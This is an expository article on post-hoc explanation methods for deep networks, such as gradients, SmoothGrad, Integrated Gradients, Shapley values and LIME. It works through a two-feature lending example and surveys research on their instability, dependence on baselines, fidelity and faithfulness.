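# Post-hoc explanations of deep networks: why they are unstable and local, and why a separate explanation model is a problem

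## How post-hoc explanations are made

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a chest X-ray or a loan applicant's record, into an output, such as the probability of disease or default. It does this through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Training on examples sets the numbers that govern these steps, which are called weights. Anyone who has the file can read the weights, but there may be millions of them, and reading them does not tell a doctor why a particular patient got a particular probability.

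A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to give the reason for a network's output after the fact. The trained network, or predictor, written $f$, is left unchanged. A separate procedure, the explainer, takes $f$ and one input $x$ and returns something short enough for a person to read. The alternative is to train an inherently interpretable model, a predictor simple enough to read directly. Critics' main complaints about post-hoc explanations are that they can change sharply when the input barely changes, that they hold only near one input or relative to a chosen point of comparison, and that they can misreport what the network computes. Whether these complaints are fair depends largely on what the methods calculate.

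People want explanations for different purposes, such as debugging. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explainer LIME, examined a classifier (not a neural network) that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right, but LIME's explanations revealed a flaw that the accuracy figure alone would not have shown. The classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

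The same paper presents explanations as grounds for trust, both for a doctor deciding whether to act on one prediction and for an organisation deciding whether to deploy a model. Explanations are also meant to provide recourse. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes an applicant who wants to know whether a higher credit score would change the predicted chance of default. Some laws require lenders and others to give reasons. Scientists hope that a network has learned a real regularity in the data that an explanation could reveal.

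### Attributions and surrogates

Explainers return attributions or surrogates. An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, meant to measure how much each feature mattered to the output. For an image, the features are pixels and the scores form a heat map, also called a saliency map. A surrogate is a simpler model $g$, often a short linear formula, fitted to imitate the predictor's outputs.

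The two overlap, because the coefficients of a linear surrogate are themselves a list of scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, went further and proposed treating every explanation of a prediction as a model in its own right. Their common form is

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i} \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_i$ is that feature's score. There is still a practical difference. One can feed a surrogate new inputs and check its outputs against the predictor's. A bare heat map makes no predictions until somebody adds a rule for reading it.

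### A network with two flat pieces

The most common nonlinear step in the networks under discussion is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes $\mathrm{relu}(t) = \max(0, t)$. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so for any particular input, each unit is either on or off. If the pattern of on and off units stays fixed, the whole network computes a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. Inputs with the same pattern form a region, and different patterns generally give different weighted sums.

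A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its output is continuous because neighbouring pieces meet at their border, but its slope can jump there. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, proved that every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function and that every such function can be computed by some ReLU network. The architecture by itself therefore does not limit how much the slope can change from one piece to the next.

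Listing the pieces of a large network is not a practical way to explain it. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the network's depth. Even counting them is hard in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman found six non-equivalent definitions of a "linear region" in use. They also proved that for networks with two or more hidden layers, deciding whether there is more than one region is already NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check).

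A function with only two pieces is small enough to work by hand. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2).$$

When $x_1$ is the larger number, the unit is on and subtracts the excess over $x_2$ from $x_1$, which leaves $x_2$. Otherwise the unit is off and the output is $x_1$. (A strict layer-by-layer network would carry $x_1$ forward as $\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - \mathrm{relu}(-x_1)$, with the same result.) Suppose a lender rates applicants by the weaker of two scores, $x_1$ for income and $x_2$ for credit history. An applicant at (0.51, 0.50) gets a rating of 0.50, and we want to know how much each score mattered.

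### Gradients

The simplest answer comes from the gradient, the list of slopes of $f$ in each input direction. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, where a pixel's weight shows how much it counts. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image $x_0$ a linear formula approximates it:

$$f(x) \approx w^{\top}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

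This is a first-order Taylor expansion, where $f$ is the network's score for one class, such as "dog". The saliency map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the colour channels. Computing it takes only one backward pass through the network.

For a ReLU network, the approximation is exact within the linear region that contains the input. The applicant at (0.51, 0.50) is in the region where $f = x_2$, so the gradient is (0, 1). In that region, the rating changes one for one with credit history and does not depend on income.

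A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though $x$ is the function's only input.

SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

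$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

SmoothGrad's attributions depend on how much noise the user chooses to add. For the loan applicant, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each score moves about 47% of the noisy copies across the line $x_1 = x_2$, to the side where income is the lower score, and SmoothGrad returns roughly (0.47, 0.53). With a standard deviation of 0.01, it returns (0.24, 0.76).

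Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses activations and gradients inside an image network to draw a coarse heat map over the image. It weights each grid of activations $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid. The heat map is $\mathrm{relu}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$.

### Comparing with a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with the flat-slope problem by looking at more than one point. Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. For images they suggest a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the slopes on the way:

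$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property with the name completeness. In practice 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

Along the line from a baseline of (0, 0) to (0.51, 0.50), credit history is always the lower score, so the slopes are (0, 1). Integrated Gradients therefore assigns $0.51 \times 0 = 0$ to income and $0.50 \times 1 = 0.50$ to credit history.

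The 2017 paper derived the method from axioms, conditions that any reasonable attribution ought to meet, and argued that these axioms single out the method among those that integrate slopes along a path. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that each single out the method among a class of attribution methods, though these results are persuasive only to the extent that the axioms are.

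Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. The features are the team. Let $v(S)$ be the predictor's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and let $F$ be the set of all features. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time.

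The two features in the lender's model can be added in two orders. If income is added first, starting from (0, 0), the rating is $\min(0.51, 0) = 0$, so income adds nothing and credit history then adds the full 0.50. In the reverse order, income adds the 0.50. The average is (0.25, 0.25), which is also complete but very different from (0, 0.50). Sundararajan and colleagues noticed the same divergence for this function at the input (1, 3), and conceded that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

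Most predictors cannot run with a feature missing, so somebody has to decide what absence means. The worked example set absent features to zero. SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, defines $v(S)$ as the average output over the data, given the values of the features in $S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

That average is hard to estimate, so a common shortcut draws the absent features from the data while ignoring the values of the present ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the shortcut and the original average agree only when the features are independent. Income and credit history are presumably not independent, so two analysts could report different "SHAP values" for the same applicant. The number of subsets also doubles with every added feature, so for images only sampling or some other approximation is feasible.

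### Fitting a surrogate

LIME uses no gradients and treats the predictor as a black box. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise: words for a text, or for an image "superpixels", which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels. It then makes many altered copies by switching random parts off, deleting a word or greying out a patch, and runs the predictor on every copy. Finally it fits a linear model to the results and gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original. In symbols, LIME picks the $g$ that minimises

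$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ marks each of its parts as on (1) or off (0), and $D$ is a distance. The coefficients are the explanation, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero ones small.

For the loan applicant there are only four on-off patterns. The predictor returns 0.50 when both scores are on and 0 for the other three. With equal weights, the best linear fit is

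$$g(z') = -0.125 + 0.25\,z'_1 + 0.25\,z'_2.$$

The coefficients match the Shapley values here, but at the applicant's input the surrogate gives 0.375 while the model gives 0.50. A linear formula cannot reproduce a minimum, so the fit spreads the error across the points it was fitted to. Lundberg and Lee proved that one choice of weights, used in Kernel SHAP, makes the regression return exact Shapley values in every case. Those weights are infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the surrogate to match the model at the input and at the baseline.

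The results for one predictor at one input, (0.51, 0.50), are these:

| Method | What the scores measure | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope at the input | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.1 | Average slope over nearby inputs | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Change in output as both scores grow together from zero | 0 | 0.50 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | Average change as scores switch on in random order | 0.25 | 0.25 |
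| LIME, equal weights | Coefficients of the best linear fit to on-off patterns | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each of these results is calculated correctly, but the methods answer different questions about the same function. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods amount to fitting a linear model to the predictor. They differ only in the neighbourhood of inputs over which they fit and in how they score the error. The eight include every method in the table if the Shapley values come from Kernel SHAP, but not Grad-CAM. An applicant who wants to know which score to raise slightly needs the gradient. The Shapley calculation, in which neither score has any effect by itself, is better for someone asking whether either score would have been enough alone. Heat maps and bar charts are usually presented without the question they answer.

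### Stability, locality, fidelity and faithfulness

An explanation can go wrong in several ways, and evidence of one is not automatically evidence of another.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Writing $E(x)$ for the explanation at $x$, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure it by the worst case within a small distance $\epsilon$:

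$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x - \tilde{x}\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|E(x) - E(\tilde{x})\|}{\|x - \tilde{x}\|}.$$

A large value means that some nearby input has a very different explanation. Explainers that draw random samples, such as LIME, can also give different explanations for the same input from one run to the next. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) reports that cutting a scanned page into many irregular patches makes repeated LIME runs more sensitive to this sampling.

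Stability alone doesn't make an explainer good, since one that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable and worthless. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits at its root on the second feature. Two inputs are identical except that this feature is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other, and the tree sends them down separate branches that may use entirely different features. A correct explanation has to change between them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that the right standard depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model wants to see its erratic dependence on background noise, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data wants the aspects the model uses consistently.

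An explanation is local if it holds only near one input. The gradient for credit history was 1, which suggests that an applicant who raises that score from 0.50 to 0.70 will gain 0.20. The actual gain is 0.01, because the slope stays at 1 only until credit history reaches 0.51, where income becomes the lower score.

Methods with a baseline also take into account how the predictor behaves farther from the input, so Bilodeau and colleagues put them in a separate category, but their scores hold only relative to the baseline. For example, the applicant can instead be compared with someone who has the same credit history but no income, which makes the baseline (0, 0.50). The predictor rates this person 0, just as it rates (0, 0), but Integrated Gradients now gives (0.50, 0). The entire attribution has moved from credit history to income, although the predictor and the applicant are unchanged.

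Fidelity is agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the predictor's on a stated set of inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes the disagreement as

$$D_\mu(g, f) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\big[(g(X) - f(X))^2\big],$$

with $\mu$ the distribution of inputs on which one compares the two. A fidelity figure without its $\mu$ means very little. The surrogate $g(x) = x_2$ has perfect fidelity to the lender's model wherever credit history is the lower score, and may be far off everywhere else. An average also hides where the errors fall. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) warns that a surrogate can be accurate over a neighbourhood as a whole and wrong in just the part of it that the explanation directs the user to.

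A faithful explanation must also correctly report what the predictor relies on or computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's real reasoning. People cannot check faithfulness by judging whether explanations seem right, because they would already have to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation.

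Researchers can disagree about how much more faithfulness requires than fidelity. The formulas $x_1 - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $x_2 - \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$ give the same output for every input, but by different steps. Sundararajan and colleagues made it an axiom that both should receive the same attribution. That is reasonable if the aim is to know which features the output depends on, but it prevents the attribution from showing how the network computes that output. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. They state this assumption without endorsing it.

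Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is the wrong target. Ribeiro and colleagues had already granted that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. Under a strict standard, a single counterexample is therefore enough to reject almost any method. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and decide whether that is enough for the intended use.

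## Experiments that change the input slightly

Suppose the lender corrects the record of the applicant at (0.51, 0.50), taking 0.01 off income and adding 0.01 to credit history. The record is now (0.50, 0.51). The rating, which is the lower of the two scores, is still 0.50, but the explanations react very differently:

| Method | At (0.51, 0.50) | At (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
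| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (0, 0.50) | (0.50, 0) |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.1 | (0.47, 0.53) | (0.53, 0.47) |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The input changes by 0.014 and the gradient by 1.41. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure instability as the ratio of the gradient's change to the input's, which here is 100. This ratio has no upper limit, and between (0.501, 0.500) and (0.500, 0.501) it is 1,000.

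The Shapley values stay the same because they depend on the predictor's outputs, which are continuous, and not on its slopes. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) derived a bound on how much Shapley values can change in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, exact Shapley values with a zero baseline change by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ per unit of distance, where $d$ is the number of features. For the lender's model, $L = 1$ and $d = 2$, so the limit is 2.8. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, the limit is $776L$, which guarantees little.

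The lender's model happens to have its border exactly where the applicant is. Finding out whether trained networks have such borders close to ordinary inputs requires experiments.

### Random noise and worst cases

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, stated worst-case instability as a constrained maximum:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(E(x),\,E(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad \mathrm{class}(x+\delta)=\mathrm{class}(x).$$

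Here $D$ measures how much two explanations differ, for example by counting the pixels that drop out of the top ranks. No pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, and the predictor must still choose the same class. The worst case matters if somebody might want to mislead the reader of an explanation, or if the reader needs a guarantee. The average over random changes is more relevant to a doctor whose scanner adds ordinary noise. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) scores explainers by this average, using small Gaussian noise.

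Ghorbani and colleagues measured both on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The network SqueezeNet classified all of them correctly. They explained each one with the gradient, with Integrated Gradients and with DeepLIFT, which compares activations inside the network with those for a baseline. They first added random noise by adding or subtracting 8 at every pixel, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards.

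That figure makes the change in the maps look larger than it is. A thousand pixels is about 2% of an image of this size, so two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top pixels, and a map can lose most of its top pixels to their immediate neighbours without looking very different. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and disturbed only local pockets. The map would probably be safe to use for checking that the network relied on the dog and not the lawn, but it would not be safe for interpreting individual pixels.

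Worst-case changes of the same size altered the map much more and visibly moved its centre. In one example, the map's focus shifted from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, although the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, but it was still far from robust.

The same paper also tested influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training examples that most influenced it. The network classified images as roses or sunflowers. After a worst-case change to the input image, on average only 2 of the 5 most influential training images remained in the top 5. For one sunflower, the top images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network became more confident that the picture showed a sunflower. Random noise had a mild effect, and the rank correlation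 between the old and new lists still averaged 0.8.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that someone can alter an image slightly to produce a map of their choosing, so a reader may not notice that anything is wrong. They tested six methods, including the gradient and Integrated Gradients, on the network VGG-16, with 100 ImageNet images for each method. For each image, they picked a second one at random and searched for a barely visible change to the first that would give it the second one's map. In one example, a picture of a dog ended up with the map of a cat. All the images kept their classification, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

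This result is stronger than a change of map under the same class label, because the network's other outputs hardly changed either. A person who sees only the image, the probabilities and the map has very little evidence of whether somebody chose the map. But finding these images took a deliberate search of hundreds or thousands of steps, and the experiment provides no evidence that they occur by chance.

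### LIME, SHAP and the local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested a wider range of explainers. For each input, they searched within a distance of 0.1 for the neighbour that maximised the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input, called a local Lipschitz estimate. They allowed 200 evaluations of the explainer per search, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A short search can underestimate the maximum but not overestimate it, so the comparison, if anything, makes LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are.

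Those two methods still did badly on a small neural network trained on a two-dimensional toy dataset. Their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points and often disagreed with each other, though both were steady for a linear classifier. On images of handwritten digits, mild random noise barely altered the network's confidence but changed some explanations dramatically. LIME was the most sensitive, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attributed to its use of only a few superpixels to build an explanation. They found that methods that alter the input are generally less stable than those that use gradients, but the gradient could also be unstable. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, they found a nearly identical image to which the network gave almost the same probability (0.7307 against 0.7308) but which had a remarkably different saliency map.

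Two differences may explain why the results for SHAP seem to conflict with the table above, where Shapley values were the most stable. First, the bound by Khan and colleagues applies to exact Shapley values, but SHAP software usually estimates them from samples, which adds variation, as LIME's sampling does. Second, for the standard tabular datasets, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explained random forests, whose outputs change in steps because they average many decision trees. No finite $L$ exists for such a predictor, so some of the instability in those tests probably comes from the forest itself.

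### Shifting the scale

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, changed the input in a way that ought to be irrelevant. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to compensate. If a unit had computed $w^{\top}x + b$, and $m$ is the shift, the new constant is $b - w^{\top}m$, which leaves every activation unchanged. The original and adjusted networks have the same weights, outputs and gradients, and differ only in how pixel brightness is encoded.

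The gradient maps were identical for both networks, but the maps from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and from multiplying the gradient by the input differed. SmoothGrad's maps differed between the networks whenever the maps it averaged did.

The lender's model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the lender records credit history as points above 0.50 and adjusts the formula so that every rating stays the same. The applicant at (0.51, 0.50) is now recorded as (0.51, 0). The gradient is still (0, 1), but gradient times input changes from (0, 0.50) to (0, 0). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changes from (0, 0.50) to (0.50, 0), because the baseline's credit history of zero now means 0.50 on the old scale.

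In the shifted digits, zero is white instead of black, so the changed map can fairly be attributed to a poor choice of baseline. Kindermans and colleagues confirmed that using a black image as the baseline restores the old map. But they also constructed a checkerboard shift for which neither the zero image nor the uniform image at the lowest pixel value was a safe baseline. The analyst has to know what the pre-processing did and which baseline makes sense after it, which is harder for audio or text, where nobody can check the map by eye.

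### Why the gradient can turn so fast

For a smooth function, calculus gives the change in the gradient to a first approximation:

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has $H = 0$ and its gradient is the same everywhere. Any other model has some curvature, and the number of inputs can magnify its effect.

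Ghorbani and colleagues work this out for the simplest nonlinear model, $f(x) = g(w^{\top}x)$, a weighted sum followed by a curve. Its gradient is $g'(w^{\top}x)\,w$, and the relative change in the score of each feature is

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla f)_i} = \frac{g''(w^{\top}x)}{g'(w^{\top}x)}\; w^{\top}\delta .$$

If each input can change by at most $\epsilon$, then $w^{\top}\delta$ is at most $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If $w$ has an L2 norm of 1 and is spread evenly over $n$ inputs, each weight has absolute value $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the sum is $\sqrt{n}$. For a colour image with 150,528 values, the sum is about 388. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the worst-case change shifts $w^{\top}x$ by 3.9, while adding or subtracting 0.01 at random typically shifts it by only 0.01, because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

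This explains the gap between random and worst-case changes in the experiments. It also fits the finding that maps for CIFAR-10, whose tiny images have 3,072 values each, were more stable than those for ImageNet.

The formula does not explain how the ranking of the features can change. Its right-hand side has no $i$, so every feature's score grows or shrinks by the same factor. The map gets brighter or dimmer, and the usual rescaling removes even that difference. The change in input also changes the output, because it changes $w^{\top}x$. A network needs at least two directions of weights, as the lender's model has, for the features to be reordered while the output stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the simple model ties the fragility of the explanation to that of the prediction, and show that a two-layer network need not. From measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images,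 they conclude that the direction that most disturbs the explanation can be at right angles to the one that most disturbs the prediction.

Dombrowski and colleagues deal with this case, in which the output stays constant while the gradient changes direction. In the lender's model, the applicants rated 0.50 lie on an L-shaped line with its corner at (0.50, 0.50), and the gradient is always perpendicular to this line. The gradient is (0, 1) for the applicant at (0.51, 0.50), on the horizontal arm, and (1, 0) for the applicant at (0.50, 0.51), on the vertical arm, so it turns by 90 degrees around the corner.

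In a network with many inputs the line becomes a surface, and how fast the perpendicular turns is the surface's curvature. ReLU networks have corners, where the curvature is infinite, so Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLU with a rounded version,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta t}\big),$$

which comes closer to the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. If $n(p)$ is the gradient at $p$ scaled to length 1, and $p$ and $p_0$ are nearby inputs with equal output, they prove that

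$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(p,p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs that stays on the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. The proof has four steps:

1. Differentiating the network twice, layer by layer, shows that the size of the Hessian is at most $\beta$ times a sum of products of the layers' weight norms.
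2. The curvature of the surface is the Hessian, restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient.
3. If the gradient is never shorter than some $c > 0$ in the neighbourhood, steps 1 and 2 put a limit on $|\lambda_{\max}|$.
4. Adding up the turning along the shortest path from $p_0$ to $p$ gives the result.

The lender's model behaves as the theorem predicts. Replacing its ReLU with a softplus turns the corner into a bend whose maximum curvature is $0.71\beta$.

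Two inputs can therefore have very different gradients because the surface bends sharply between them or because the path along it is much longer than the straight line. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it can't prove that a particular network is unstable. For a ReLU network, $\beta$ is infinite, so the theorem sets no limit on the difference. Even for a softplus network, $C$ contains products of weight norms over all the layers, which will usually make the bound too large to be useful as a number. The theorem is useful because it identifies what has to be small for the gradient to be steady. It covers only the gradient, although the experiments suggest that other methods follow the same pattern.

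### Is the network to blame?

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves raise the main reply to this criticism. A gradient is the slope of the network's output at one input. The gradients before and after the input changes can both be correct, because the network's slope can differ between the two inputs.

A correct gradient map has to change at the border, just as a correct explanation of the decision tree has to change between 2.99 and 3.01, which the tree sends down separate branches. The instability of a gradient map is therefore not evidence that the map is unfaithful.

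The reply still leaves the user with a problem, because if the lender's scores are only accurate to within 0.02, nobody knows which side of the border the applicant is really on. "Only your credit history matters" is then true of the numbers on file, but the lender can't responsibly tell the applicant that. When a function varies this quickly, a more accurate gradient is less useful. The reply also doesn't cover the shifted digits, where the function did not vary at all, or LIME, whose scores are not slopes at a point.

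Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, take the reply further by arguing that the usual measures of stability mix up faults in the explainer with faults in the network. A network may respond differently to inputs that look alike to people. For one test image, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value caused misclassification about half the time, and noise of up to 0.06 did so 85% of the time. They therefore count two inputs as similar only if the network's raw score for the predicted class is also similar, and they train a small generator for each image to produce such inputs. They then measure the average distance between the explanations.

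To test it, they trained a good and a bad network on each of three image collections. On chest X-rays, the good network was 94.5% accurate and the bad one 76.5%. A standard sensitivity measure ranked the explainers differently for the two networks. For example, a method called Guided Backpropagation came third in stability for the good X-ray network and last for the bad one. On all three collections, the new measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both networks.

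Counting inputs as similar only when the predictor treats them alike is an improvement for comparing explainers, but the earlier results still stand. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the whole output nearly constant, and the lender's model keeps it exactly constant, so neither case relies on inputs that the predictor treats differently. Equal outputs also don't guarantee that the network reached them in the same way. The condition is loose in practice too. Kiourti and colleagues allowed the raw score to differ by up to 5, which changes the odds between that class and any other by a factor of about 150 if the other scores stay the same. A consistent ranking of explainers can still be wrong, since an explainer that always returned the same map would come first every time.

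Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the network's internal representation or output, instead of the change in the input. They found several popular methods unstable by such measures. A change in the explanation counts for less under these measures if the network's representation or output also changed a lot. The gradient's change in the lender's example would still count in full, because the output does not change and the one hidden unit only goes from 0.01 to 0.

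### Smoothing and its price

If the gradient changes too sharply, one remedy is to smooth it. Sarpong and Commey name the instability of raw gradients as one of the main reasons for inventing SmoothGrad. Dombrowski and colleagues instead recommend leaving the predictor unchanged and computing the explanation from a copy in which softplus units replace the ReLUs. This takes one pass through the network, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad. In their tests, lowering the softplus parameter $\beta$ restored the original maps of the manipulated images. Both kinds of smoothing were also much more robust to changes designed to account for the smoothing.

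Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and unlimited samples, a SmoothGrad explanation changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The multiple is proportional to the predictor's steepest slope, $\nabla f_{\max}$, divided by $\sigma$, and does not depend on the number of features. The published multiple, $\nabla f_{\max}/(2\sigma)$, is slightly too small. For the lender's model with noise of 0.1 it gives 5, but SmoothGrad changes at a rate of 5.6 between the two applicants, compared with 100 for the raw gradient. Doubling the constant corrects the proof, and it still follows that more noise makes the explanation steadier.

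The same paper proved that SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME for continuous features converge to the same explanation, so the guarantee covers both. The bound on the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of features for the simplified LIME. In experiments, far fewer samples than these bounds require were enough.

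Smoothing produces an explanation of a different function from the original model. Averaging the gradient over noisy inputs gives exactly the gradient of the averaged output. With noise of 0.1, the averaged version of the lender's model rates the applicant at 0.45 instead of 0.50. Softplus units with $\beta = 1$, a value that Dombrowski and colleagues found to work well for image networks, would make the lender's explanation almost perfectly steady, at about (0.50, 0.50) for both applicants, but would change the rating to −0.19. With $\beta = 100$, the rating is 0.497, close to the original 0.50, but the explanation changes from (0.27, 0.73) to (0.73, 0.27) between the two applicants.

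Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, describe smoothing methods in general as building a surrogate and explaining that. In their account, the grain in a gradient map reflects the network's real reliance on very fine detail, sometimes on single pixels, rather than noise that needs removing. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how rounded their ReLUs were, and found that sharper ReLUs produced grainier maps. They call the difference in fine detail between the original map and the smoothed one the explanation gap. A user who sees only the smoothed map would not learn that the network depends on such detail.

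Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, seem to contradict this. They agree that stability alone is worthless, but argue that moderate smoothing improves stability and fidelity together. Their measure of infidelity for an attribution $\phi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big],$$

the average squared error when one uses the scores to predict how the output responds to a random change $I$ in the input.

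The lender's model shows how both sides can be right. Suppose the changes of interest have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each score. The gradient at (0.51, 0.50) then has an infidelity of 0.0089, and SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 has about half that, 0.0045. Many of these changes cross the border, where the gradient is wrong and SmoothGrad's average is a reasonable compromise. If the changes are only about 0.001, practically none cross the border. The gradient is then almost exact, while SmoothGrad's error is about two-thirds the size of a typical change in the rating. SmoothGrad is guaranteed to have the lowest possible infidelity only when its noise matches the changes of interest. Kiourti and colleagues replaced large sets of pixels with a baseline value and checked whether the attribution scores predicted the effect. They found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had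 the lowest fidelity.

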